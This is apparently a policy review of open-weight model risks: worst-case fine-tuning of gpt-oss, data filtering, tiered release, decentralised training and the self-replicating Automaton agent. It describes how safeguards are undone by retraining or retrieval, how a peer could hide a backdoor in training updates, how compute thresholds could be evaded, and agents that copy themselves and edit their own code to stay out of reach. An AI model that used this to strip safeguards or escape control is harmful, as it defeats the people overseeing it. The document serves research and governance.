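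In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On one internal test, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than the human experts, so a study of refusals alone would have missed what the model could do.

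In cybersecurity, the altered model never outperformed o3. Even before the extra training, gpt-oss did well on the easiest hacking puzzles, but no model, including o3, got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. The extra training added little because most failures came from problems unrelated to hacking knowledge, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. These results were outdated within a year, when Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack.

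The team concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, which looks reasonable on the evidence. If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the team trained only gpt-oss towards misuse. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might have got more out of the model.

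The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI could monitor and ban o3's users, so an open model of equal ability carries more risk. The margin may also have been thin, because only weeks earlier OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such tests as necessary for judging the worst an open model could do.

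### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

Developers add most safeguards after a model has learned the dangerous material, and these safeguards tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Casper and colleagues report that even the best of them last only several hundred steps when independent testers retrain the protected models, where a step is one small update to the weights. *TamperBench* (2026) covered 21 open models and found current defences of this type largely unsuccessful.

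O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning hazardous material by filtering it out of the training text. Their filter first looked for keywords, such as "pathogen". Documents with several of these words went to a small AI model, which judged whether the content was hazardous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version discarded every document that the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the main training text, much of it harmless. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

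To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the standard question set right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

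The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. This durability is useful because most people who adapt a model have innocent purposes and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

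But 10,000 training steps take little computation. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, assuming a suitable dataset is available. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think the data is the real obstacle, because the relatively harmless dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to create. That expense could well stop a lone amateur, though probably not a government. The protection also ends once someone with the data retrains a model and shares the copy.

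The team also tried teaching models false biology, which failed to improve on filtering and often raised their scores on the hazardous topics.

A mild filter may have no effect. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The remaining half still contained a lot of biology, so this result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*.

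### Whether filtering works on larger models

Follow-up studies in 2026 mostly found that filtering has more effect as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in computing power. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening as models grew to 5 billion parameters.

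Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data reduced performance on viruses, especially in larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. But most of the drop in the largest model came from one family of viruses, so the protection was uneven. Retraining restored nearly all the lost performance and cost about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

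That cost rose roughly in proportion to size between the two largest models. If that trend continued, reversing the filter on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000, which many individuals could afford. Rathi and Radford's results are even less encouraging, because their larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover.

A more active method might do better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them during training to push the model away from medical knowledge. The table shows how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

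| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 170,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens |
| 224 million | 120,000 tokens | 170,000 tokens | 470,000 tokens |
| 521 million | 120,000 tokens | 160,000 tokens | 1,580,000 tokens |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens | 2,090,000 tokens |

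Suppression was about three times as durable as filtering alone in the smallest model and twenty times in the largest. The trend is promising, but 2 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's training data. These figures are all far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the tests differ. A model may learn to predict medical prose well before it can answer hard medical questions.

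It is unclear whether these results would hold for frontier models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Larger models learn more from each document, so they might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list both possibilities as open questions.

Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking. Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology consists of specific facts from a small share of documents, while hacking relies on the same programming skills that defenders need. Moonshot filtered out hacking data, but K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 at network attacks. Nobody can say how much the filtering helped without an unfiltered K3.1 Pro for comparison.

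### Models that can look things up

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote an open-book test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models did well, because they could read and reason even though they lacked the facts. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous topics, made them much worse at using the abstract. But every combination of safeguards failed when the team both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

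An agent with a search tool can find such text itself. OpenAI reported that web browsing accounted for part of the improvement in gpt-oss's biology scores, though it hardly helped with hacking. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tested ordinary open models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. Every model gave its most harmful answers when a document it retrieved contained the requested information, even though the documents came from relatively safe sources such as Wikipedia. Irrelevant documents made the models safer, so the information seems to have mattered more than the longer prompt.

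One reply, made by O'Brien and colleagues, is that a person who can search the web doesn't need the model. This is somewhat persuasive when the answer is on a single page, but less so when the work involves finding forty papers, noticing which are wrong and combining the rest. An AI agent would save a novice the most time on that kind of work.

A filtered model might still be worse at that kind of work. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test would be valuable because the result would largely determine whether filtering is worthwhile when most models have search tools. Until someone runs one, developers should probably assume that a filtered model with a search tool is nearly as capable as an unfiltered one.

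### What tiered release would require

Some models would be too dangerous to publish even with the best available safeguards. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose matching the degree of openness to the evidence of safety. The developer would make a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims about the model to test results. The proposal has no numbered tiers or thresholds, and it does not list the evidence for each level of access, but its reasoning seems to require something like this:

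| Access | Who could use the model | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | The model could not enable severe harm, even after hostile retraining and with search tools |
| Verified access | Approved researchers, who receive the weights | The scientific benefit is clear, and recipients can keep the weights secure |
| Sandbox | Researchers who can query the model but never hold the weights | Users cannot extract the weights, and someone monitors what they do |

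A developer that could not meet any of these conditions would not release the model at all. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that this might eventually leave most of the world without access to the strongest models.

On current evidence, a developer could justify an open download only by showing that the model is too weak to do severe harm, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. No known safeguard is strong enough to justify releasing an otherwise dangerous model this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards a key gap in the evidence. More research might change this, but for now the sensible policy is to test the worst a model can do and treat filtering as extra protection.

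Verified access, which Özcan and colleagues compare to medical databases that only approved researchers may use, has a different weakness. After one leak, anyone can download the model. Meta tried something similar in 2023 with its first LLaMA model, and the weights were circulating publicly within about a week. A sandbox is safer because the developer keeps the weights and can close a user's account.

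Roland and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to make such arrangements. They train one model with removable modules for subjects such as virology. The developer could release a version without the virology module to the public and let approved laboratories use the full version on its servers. In their tests, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, so the public version would presumably share filtering's weaknesses.

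### Who would judge

OpenAI set the threshold for gpt-oss, ran most of the tests and decided whether to release it. It deserves credit for publishing the study and bringing in SecureBio, but a company that wants to release a model should not be the only judge of whether it is safe. Özcan and colleagues would have government AI safety institutes set thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They point to the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, which has a scientific board to assess new technology. Security agencies could contribute classified knowledge of threats that a company would not see.

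The institutes are not all ready for this. They have different priorities, and few can delay a release. Moonshot, for example, did not need approval from the British and American testers to publish Kimi K3. Experts can also agree on the facts but disagree about what to do. Özcan and colleagues describe two reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Both found that creating such a weapon still took substantial expertise, but RAND treated the danger as much more urgent, partly because it looked at general-purpose models instead of specialised biology tools. A release standard would have to state how much risk is acceptable, which is both a political and a scientific choice.

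Supporters of decentralisation will fairly object that any such judge is another central authority, open to pressure and favouritism. But its power would be narrower than the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. The judge could stop people from getting a new open model but couldn't take away one they had already downloaded. Published thresholds and a right of appeal would limit its power further.

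### When a rival skips the tests

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Those models may have been just as safe, but outsiders could not tell. If one had been dangerous, OpenAI's caution would have achieved little, because an attacker could have used that model instead.

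The most serious problem for tiered release is that some developers may not follow it. Suppose ten developers can each build a dangerous model and nine of them hold back. The public still gets the tenth developer's model, and the other nine can now argue that releasing theirs would add no further risk. A standard that binds only some developers mostly gives defenders more time, while the careful developers lose users to the careless one.

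Governments could reduce this problem without a worldwide agreement. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so an institute could run a worst-case study as soon as a rival published the weights. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, which a government could afford. Nobody could recall the model, but defenders would learn from the results what to prepare for. Developers could also no longer cite an untested rival as proof that a capability was already public. Governments could then require large hosting companies to restrict models that fail, though private copies would remain.

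Stopping the first release requires authority over whoever releases the model. China's proposed export rules might provide that authority over Moonshot, and the European Commission can keep a model off the EU market. But a model that strangers train together over the internet may have no developer to write a safety case.

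## Covenant-72B and training without a single owner

In March 2026 the start-up Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B, a language model that at least 70 participants had trained together over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. The model roughly matched one that Meta had trained in its own data centres in 2023. Strangers can therefore build a useful model together, though not one close to the strongest. But Covenant AI made most of the important decisions, so the model did have a developer that could have written a safety case. A month after the announcement, Covenant AI left Bittensor, complaining that one man controlled the network.

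### Why home internet seems too slow

A model learns through a long series of small corrections to its parameters. In ordinary training, each chip processes its share of a batch of text and calculates how every parameter should change. The chips then average their results, update the model and start the next batch. Because the chips must share results after every batch, data centres connect them with links thousands of times faster than home broadband.

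Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long the same process would take over a home connection. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each correction takes up 32 bits, and a machine has to send its own corrections and receive everyone else's. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, one update takes

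2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about 8 days. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. Communication alone would take about 5,000 years. To keep each exchange under ten minutes, the model could have only about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size.

### How to communicate less

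One remedy is for the machines to communicate less often. In 2023, researchers at Google published a method called DiLoCo, in which each machine independently trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The machines then average their total changes and continue from the same updated model. With up to 500 steps between exchanges, the researchers found only a small loss in performance, while traffic fell 500-fold.

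The copies diverge while they train separately because each learns from different text. Averaging several good corrections doesn't always produce a good one, so some computation is wasted, and the waste grows with the number of machines. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight wastes about a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

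The machines can also shrink their updates by rounding the numbers and leaving out the less important ones. Each machine stores what it leaves out and adds it to its next update, so most of the information gets through eventually.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that combined both remedies. The machines divided each update into blocks of up to 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest changes in each full block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a full block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Because the machines also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400. By the same rough arithmetic, the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example would shrink to a little over one year.

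Both remedies require every participant to have enough memory for a whole copy of the model. A third approach splits the model, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Someone with a single gaming card can then help train a model far too big for that card. But the machines must communicate at every step, and one slow machine can hold up the others.

Splitting works better for large models than for small ones. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the calculation each machine does, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Pluralis Research, a start-up working on this approach, has found a way to compress the intermediate results up to 100-fold.

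### How the run worked

Covenant AI expected each participant, or peer, to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are designed for data centres. The peers alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so they spent about 94.5% of the time training. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model that the company Prime Intellect trained with approved participants, even though that model was only a seventh of the size.

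Covenant-72B was trained over the ordinary internet, but a home connection would hardly have been practical. Even after compression, each update was about 2 gigabytes. A home connection uploading at 60 megabits per second would need more than four minutes to send one, and each peer also had to download every other peer's update.

At most 20 peers could contribute to each round, and on average about 17 did. Around 24 were active at any time, so that spares could replace any that dropped out.

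Open participation also makes it possible to cheat, and peers have more reason to do so when they earn digital tokens for their work. A peer might copy someone else's update or try to ruin the model. The run therefore used a system called Gauntlet, in which a validator scored the updates and chose which ones to include. Unlike a validator on Ethereum, which checks whether transactions are valid, this one judged the quality of the peers' work. It ran quick checks on every peer, such as whether the peer was online and in sync with the current model. It then took a sample of peers, applied each one's update to the model and measured whether the model got better at predicting text.

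To catch copying, Gauntlet gave each peer its own share of the training text. An honest peer's update should improve the model more on that text than on other text, so a peer received a negative score if its update helped more on other text. Because any single test was noisy, the validator kept a running ranking of peers. It also scaled the updates so that one very large update could not dominate the rest.

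These checks seem to have worked well enough to produce a good model, but they measured the usefulness of updates, not their safety. A peer could perhaps have hidden a backdoor in otherwise useful work, since an update can improve the model's predictions and still teach it something harmful. An honest majority would offer limited protection, because honest peers would have no reliable way to detect the backdoor.

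### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, including Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and K2, from the open research project LLM360 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the seven tests, with INTELLECT-1 for comparison.

| | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 (65B) | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
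|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as LLaMA-2 with little more than half as much training text, but it also benefited from large improvements in training data and methods since 2023. The result therefore doesn't rule out a loss of quality from decentralised training. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same data in a single data centre. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not fully controlled.

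The chat version's results were also mixed. It scored 26% on competition mathematics problems, against 11% for LLaMA-2's chat version and 19% for K2's. On difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 55%, against 63% for LLaMA-2's and 70% for K2's.

All these models are weak by the standards of 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. He estimates that the run used about 160 chips at a time, while frontier models take tens or hundreds of thousands. Only four months later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 39 times as many parameters. Covenant-72B adds almost nothing to what an attacker could already download, so it matters for safety because of how it was trained.

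### Who was in control

Covenant AI chose the model's design and training data, and adjusted the training during the run. It changed the schedule when too few peers took part to meet it, and reduced the weight given to each combined update when progress stalled near the end. The team then did the chat training itself, outside the network. The peers supplied computing power, and their main freedom was that they could leave.

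Participants also needed a lot of money. Steffen Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos runs a rival training project on the same blockchain, estimates in *Orion-100B* that a peer's hardware costs about $50 an hour to rent, which comes to about $36,000 a month. His description of the Covenant-72B run as permissionless "in the protocol sense but emphatically not in the participation sense" is fair, despite his competing interest.

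The peers exchanged their updates through storage provided by Cloudflare, an American internet company. Cloudflare could have interrupted training by closing the accounts, at least until the team found another host.

Bittensor pays people in its own currency, TAO, for AI-related work. It consists of many projects called subnets, each with its own task and scoring system. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* lists three platforms the company was building on Bittensor: Templar for the initial training of models, Basilica for renting out computing power, and Grail for further training. Covenant-72B came from Templar.

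On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". Three keyholders must approve changes to the network, and Dare claimed that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled all three. He accused Steeves of cutting off new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own discussion channels, shutting down some of its infrastructure, and selling tokens to pressure the company. TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours.

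Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend payments to a subnet, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, but said he had later restored that ability. He said he did not know what the charge about infrastructure referred to.

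The two accounts of the payments may be compatible, because buying or selling a subnet's tokens on Bittensor changes how much new currency the subnet receives. A wealthy holder can therefore reduce a project's income by selling its tokens, without any special privilege.

Steeves did not answer the charge that he controlled the three keyholders, and outsiders can't easily settle whether he did. Even if the keyholders were independent of one another, someone who wanted to capture the network would have only three people to coerce. Allen and colleagues' definition of decentralisation rules out control by any small cluster of entities, so under that definition Bittensor's upgrades were not decentralised.

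The freedom to leave protected Covenant AI, which took its team elsewhere. People who had invested in its subnets were worse off, and some complained that they had no warning. Its old subnet carried on. By late April it was planning to train a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

Covenant AI, Cloudflare or Bittensor's keyholders could probably have stopped or delayed the run during training. None of them can stop people from using the finished model, because Covenant AI published its weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It also published saved versions from earlier in the run, so if someone had stopped the training halfway, another group with enough chips could have continued from the latest published version.

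### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

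Slow connections no longer look like the main obstacle to decentralised training. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible. Epoch AI later concluded in a review that combining the known ways of reducing network traffic would probably make it feasible, with some loss of quality.

Getting enough computing power is a bigger problem. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated the movements of proteins for medical research. A network of that size training a model for 100 days would do about as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Even this may be an overestimate, since Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that Folding@home's raw speed does not translate directly to AI training.

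Bitcoin's participants have built about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same money would buy a data centre big enough for a frontier model. Their machines can't train AI because they can do only one kind of calculation, but they show how much people will spend when a network pays them well. Someone would have to fund similar pay for AI training, and Bitcoin's rewards come from a currency worth far more than TAO.

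Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

Decentralised runs could produce dangerous models without catching up with the frontier, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one exists. It therefore also matters when they will reach the scale of today's frontier. Growing 20-fold a year, they would close a 1,000-fold gap in only about 2.3 years, and better training methods would shorten that. Defenders would have that time to prepare, much longer than the four to seven months by which ordinary open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking.

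Growth since then seems to have been slower. The table compares INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B with two later runs. The last column estimates training compute relative to Covenant-72B, which is set at 100, using the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who took part | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved peers | 13 |
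| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with eight B200 chips | 100 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | Macrocosmos, on 48 rented chips | 0.1 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | 5 |

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days to save money. Macrocosmos was testing a way to split a large model among single chips in five American data centres, and training ran at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent setup in one place. The chips were all rented for the test, so it did not involve machines run by strangers. Macrocosmos had tried an open run with a much smaller model in June 2025, and Cruz writes that it failed almost immediately because of overload and attacks.

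Pluralis-8B comes closest to the popular picture of people training AI at home. *Agora* (2026), the report on the run, describes how machines joined and left throughout the 40 days of training. But the run used about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's computation. If growth had continued at 20 times a year, somebody would have finished a run nearly ten times larger than Covenant-72B by the end of 2026, and neither run comes close. The trillion-parameter run planned on Bittensor could return growth to that rate, if its organisers can find enough chips and train for long enough.

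### One company's sites or a network of strangers

News reports often use "decentralised training" to describe one company training a model across several data centres. The largest AI companies do this because they are running out of places where they can get enough electricity for a single giant data centre. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, but it still owned the result and could stop the run at any time. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, and reserve "decentralised" for runs in which a community provides the computing power and nobody coordinates it centrally.

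Nobody has yet achieved fully decentralised training by this strict definition. Covenant-72B was partly decentralised, because one team coordinated machines that strangers provided.

Distributed and decentralised training use similar techniques but have nearly opposite effects on who holds power. Distributed training helps the largest companies grow beyond the limits of the local electricity supply. Any method that reduces communication between machines is available to them too, and they have far more chips to use it with. Decentralised training might reduce their dominance, which is the main reason its supporters want it. Kryś and colleagues add that it could let models learn from private data, such as records from people's cars, without the owners having to give the data to a company.

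Distributed training is also much easier for governments to oversee. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, however many sites they use. Governments could track their chip purchases. Linking the sites also requires long fibre-optic cables, which are hard to lay in secret.

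### Rules that depend on visible data centres

Several laws use the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of how dangerous the model might be. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a Californian law has a threshold of 10²⁶. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10²³, about a twentieth of the European threshold, so neither rule would have applied even if a single company had trained the model in one building.

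Such thresholds are easiest to enforce when large runs need large data centres, which use so much power that nobody can hide them. Kryś and colleagues worry that developers could now split a run among several cloud companies so that no part looks large enough to report. They think cloud companies might detect this by sharing information about their customers, but consider progress on such arrangements too slow.

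They conclude that computing power still matters, because the new methods reduce communication while the amount of calculation stays the same or rises. Training a frontier model still requires a huge number of advanced chips, so export controls on those chips remain useful.

Further training is a more immediate problem for the thresholds because it needs less computation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training reinforces the attempts that scored well. Most of the machines only have to generate attempts, and they can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections matter much less. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues note that later tests cast doubt on whether the extra training had improved the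 model.

A group of strangers who wanted a dangerous model would therefore have little reason to train one from scratch, because they could download Kimi K3 and improve it. As long as companies publish strong open weights, decentralised training adds fairly little to what attackers can get. It would matter much more if those companies stopped publishing, or if governments such as China's made them stop, because it could then become the main source of new open models.

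### Finding secret runs

A company might also spread its own hardware across smaller sites to avoid regulation. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated this and found that a determined, well-funded developer could probably exceed existing thresholds without using any site large enough to attract attention, though it would cost more than using a single data centre.

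He doubts that governments could prevent it by limiting internet speeds or watching traffic. His main recommendation is to track the chips. A public registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip and when it changes hands. This would work especially well against scattered training, which is less efficient and so needs more chips. Chips could also help prove their location by replying to a coded challenge from a server at a known location, which would time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is nearby. If many chips stopped answering, the authorities would know something was wrong.

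Another possibility is to build chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, an idea related to the hardware pause that Buterin proposes. Rahman would also require owners to register clusters with a lot of memory, not only those with a lot of processing power, because memory limits the size of the model a cluster can train. He recommends inspections, forensic accounting and whistleblower programmes as well. A secret training run at many sites needs staff and money, and the longer it lasts, the more chances someone has to report it.

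These measures seem well suited to a company with thousands of data-centre chips. They would be less effective for a run like Pluralis-8B, which used mostly consumer hardware. Registering every privately owned gaming card would be far more intrusive, and would be hard to justify while such runs produce models as weak as Pluralis-8B.

### Whom to tell to stop

A network that anyone can join is much easier to find than a secret training run, because it has to advertise for participants. Covenant AI published progress reports, and the blockchain showed how many peers were taking part. A regulator would have more trouble finding someone who could obey an order to stop the training.

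At present, a government that objected to a run like Covenant-72B could intervene fairly easily by going to the team coordinating it, the company storing the updates or the companies renting out the chips. Supporters of decentralisation are trying to remove these points of control, as the developers of Tornado Cash did when they gave up the power to change its pools. If they succeed, a regulator might have to persuade or pursue the peers one by one. Removing the coordinator would also remove the only party able to test the model for dangerous abilities and halt training if it found any.

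Splitting a model among its participants could allow some control after training as well. If nobody ever held all the parts and the network never published them, anyone who wanted to use the model would need the cooperation of others, who could refuse harmful requests or withdraw their parts. This would be closer to a blockchain than to open weights, because no participant could act alone. It would probably be fragile, since an attacker might join under many names and collect the parts one at a time, and a single complete copy would end this control. It would also be much slower than running the model in one place. But it is one of the few ways people might still be able to stop a model that has no owner.

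For ordinary open weights, the remaining control is over the chips and hosting companies that large models need. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network that ran models on its members' own machines would weaken that control. An agent that could rent new machines whenever it lost the old ones would also weaken it.

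## Automaton and AI agents that pay for their own computing

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, an AI agent meant to earn money, rent its own computing and start copies of itself with no person in charge. Evidence so far suggests such agents spend far more than they earn. Automaton also depended on several companies, including Wen's own, that could have switched it off. But other developers are working to remove these dependencies, and a profitable agent that had none could be very hard to stop.

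### How Automaton works

Wen announced Automaton on 17 February with an essay about "Web 4.0", an internet whose main users would be AI agents. He argues that models are already intelligent enough to do useful work, but that a person still has to log in or approve a payment whenever an agent needs a server or domain name, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026).

Automaton removes that person by giving the agent a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent pays in stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of the dollar, through a standard called x402 that lets websites charge programs automatically. The standard is named after "402 Payment Required", a web error code that went almost unused for 28 years. Allen and colleagues explain that earlier attempts at tiny online payments failed because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. Software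 can make such decisions quickly.

According to Conway Research's own description of *Automaton*, whoever launches an agent gives it a name and a first instruction. The agent then repeatedly considers its situation, takes an action and looks at the result. It switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks when its balance runs low, and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can edit its own code while running. If it has money to spare, it can rent another server and start a copy that has its own wallet and instruction.

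Every agent also has three rules, which its copies inherit. The most important forbids harming people, deceiving them or breaking into computers, even if the agent would otherwise run out of money. Conway Research says the agent cannot edit these rules. But the software is open source, so anyone can delete them before launching an agent, much as users of open-weight models can remove safeguards.

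### What the agents earned

Two days after the announcement, Wen said that thousands of agents were checking for new versions of the software. He was loading $1,000 of server credit at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. This is evidence that many people tried Automaton, but it does little to show whether the agents could support themselves, because Wen was paying for much of their computing. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* noted at the time that nobody had verified whether the service worked at any meaningful scale.

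Wen was vague about the agents' income, saying that agents with a profitable strategy would keep it secret, as human traders do. That is plausible, but it means outsiders can't tell whether any agent has such a strategy.

The few detailed accounts are discouraging. One user reported in the project's issue tracker that an Automaton agent had run for 14 days, completed 276 goals and spent $39.26 on its model without earning anything. Many of the goals were tasks such as creating another batch of proposals, which brought in no customers.

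A different agent did slightly better. According to *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog by samiopenlife written in the agent's voice, the agent had a budget of about $30 a day, and all five of its ways of making money failed within 40 days. Even Claudius, an agent that Anthropic set up to run a small shop, failed commercially when it first ran the business alone, so Anthropic gave it another AI agent as a manager.

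Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition that an agent has to meet to support itself:

expected revenue ≥ model use + other tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

The samiopenlife agent earned about 63 cents a day, so its costs would have had to fall 47-fold for it to break even. Qu and colleagues mention a cheap model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, but at that price the agent's daily income would pay for less than 40 minutes. They also cite a 2025 test in which the best agent completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure probably understates what they could earn now.

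Some agents have made money, mostly by attracting attention. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account, promoted a joke cryptocurrency it held until the holding was worth over $1 million. This doesn't show that an agent can pay for its computing by doing useful work. Truth Terminal was a novelty, and a thousand copies of it could hardly have attracted the same attention.

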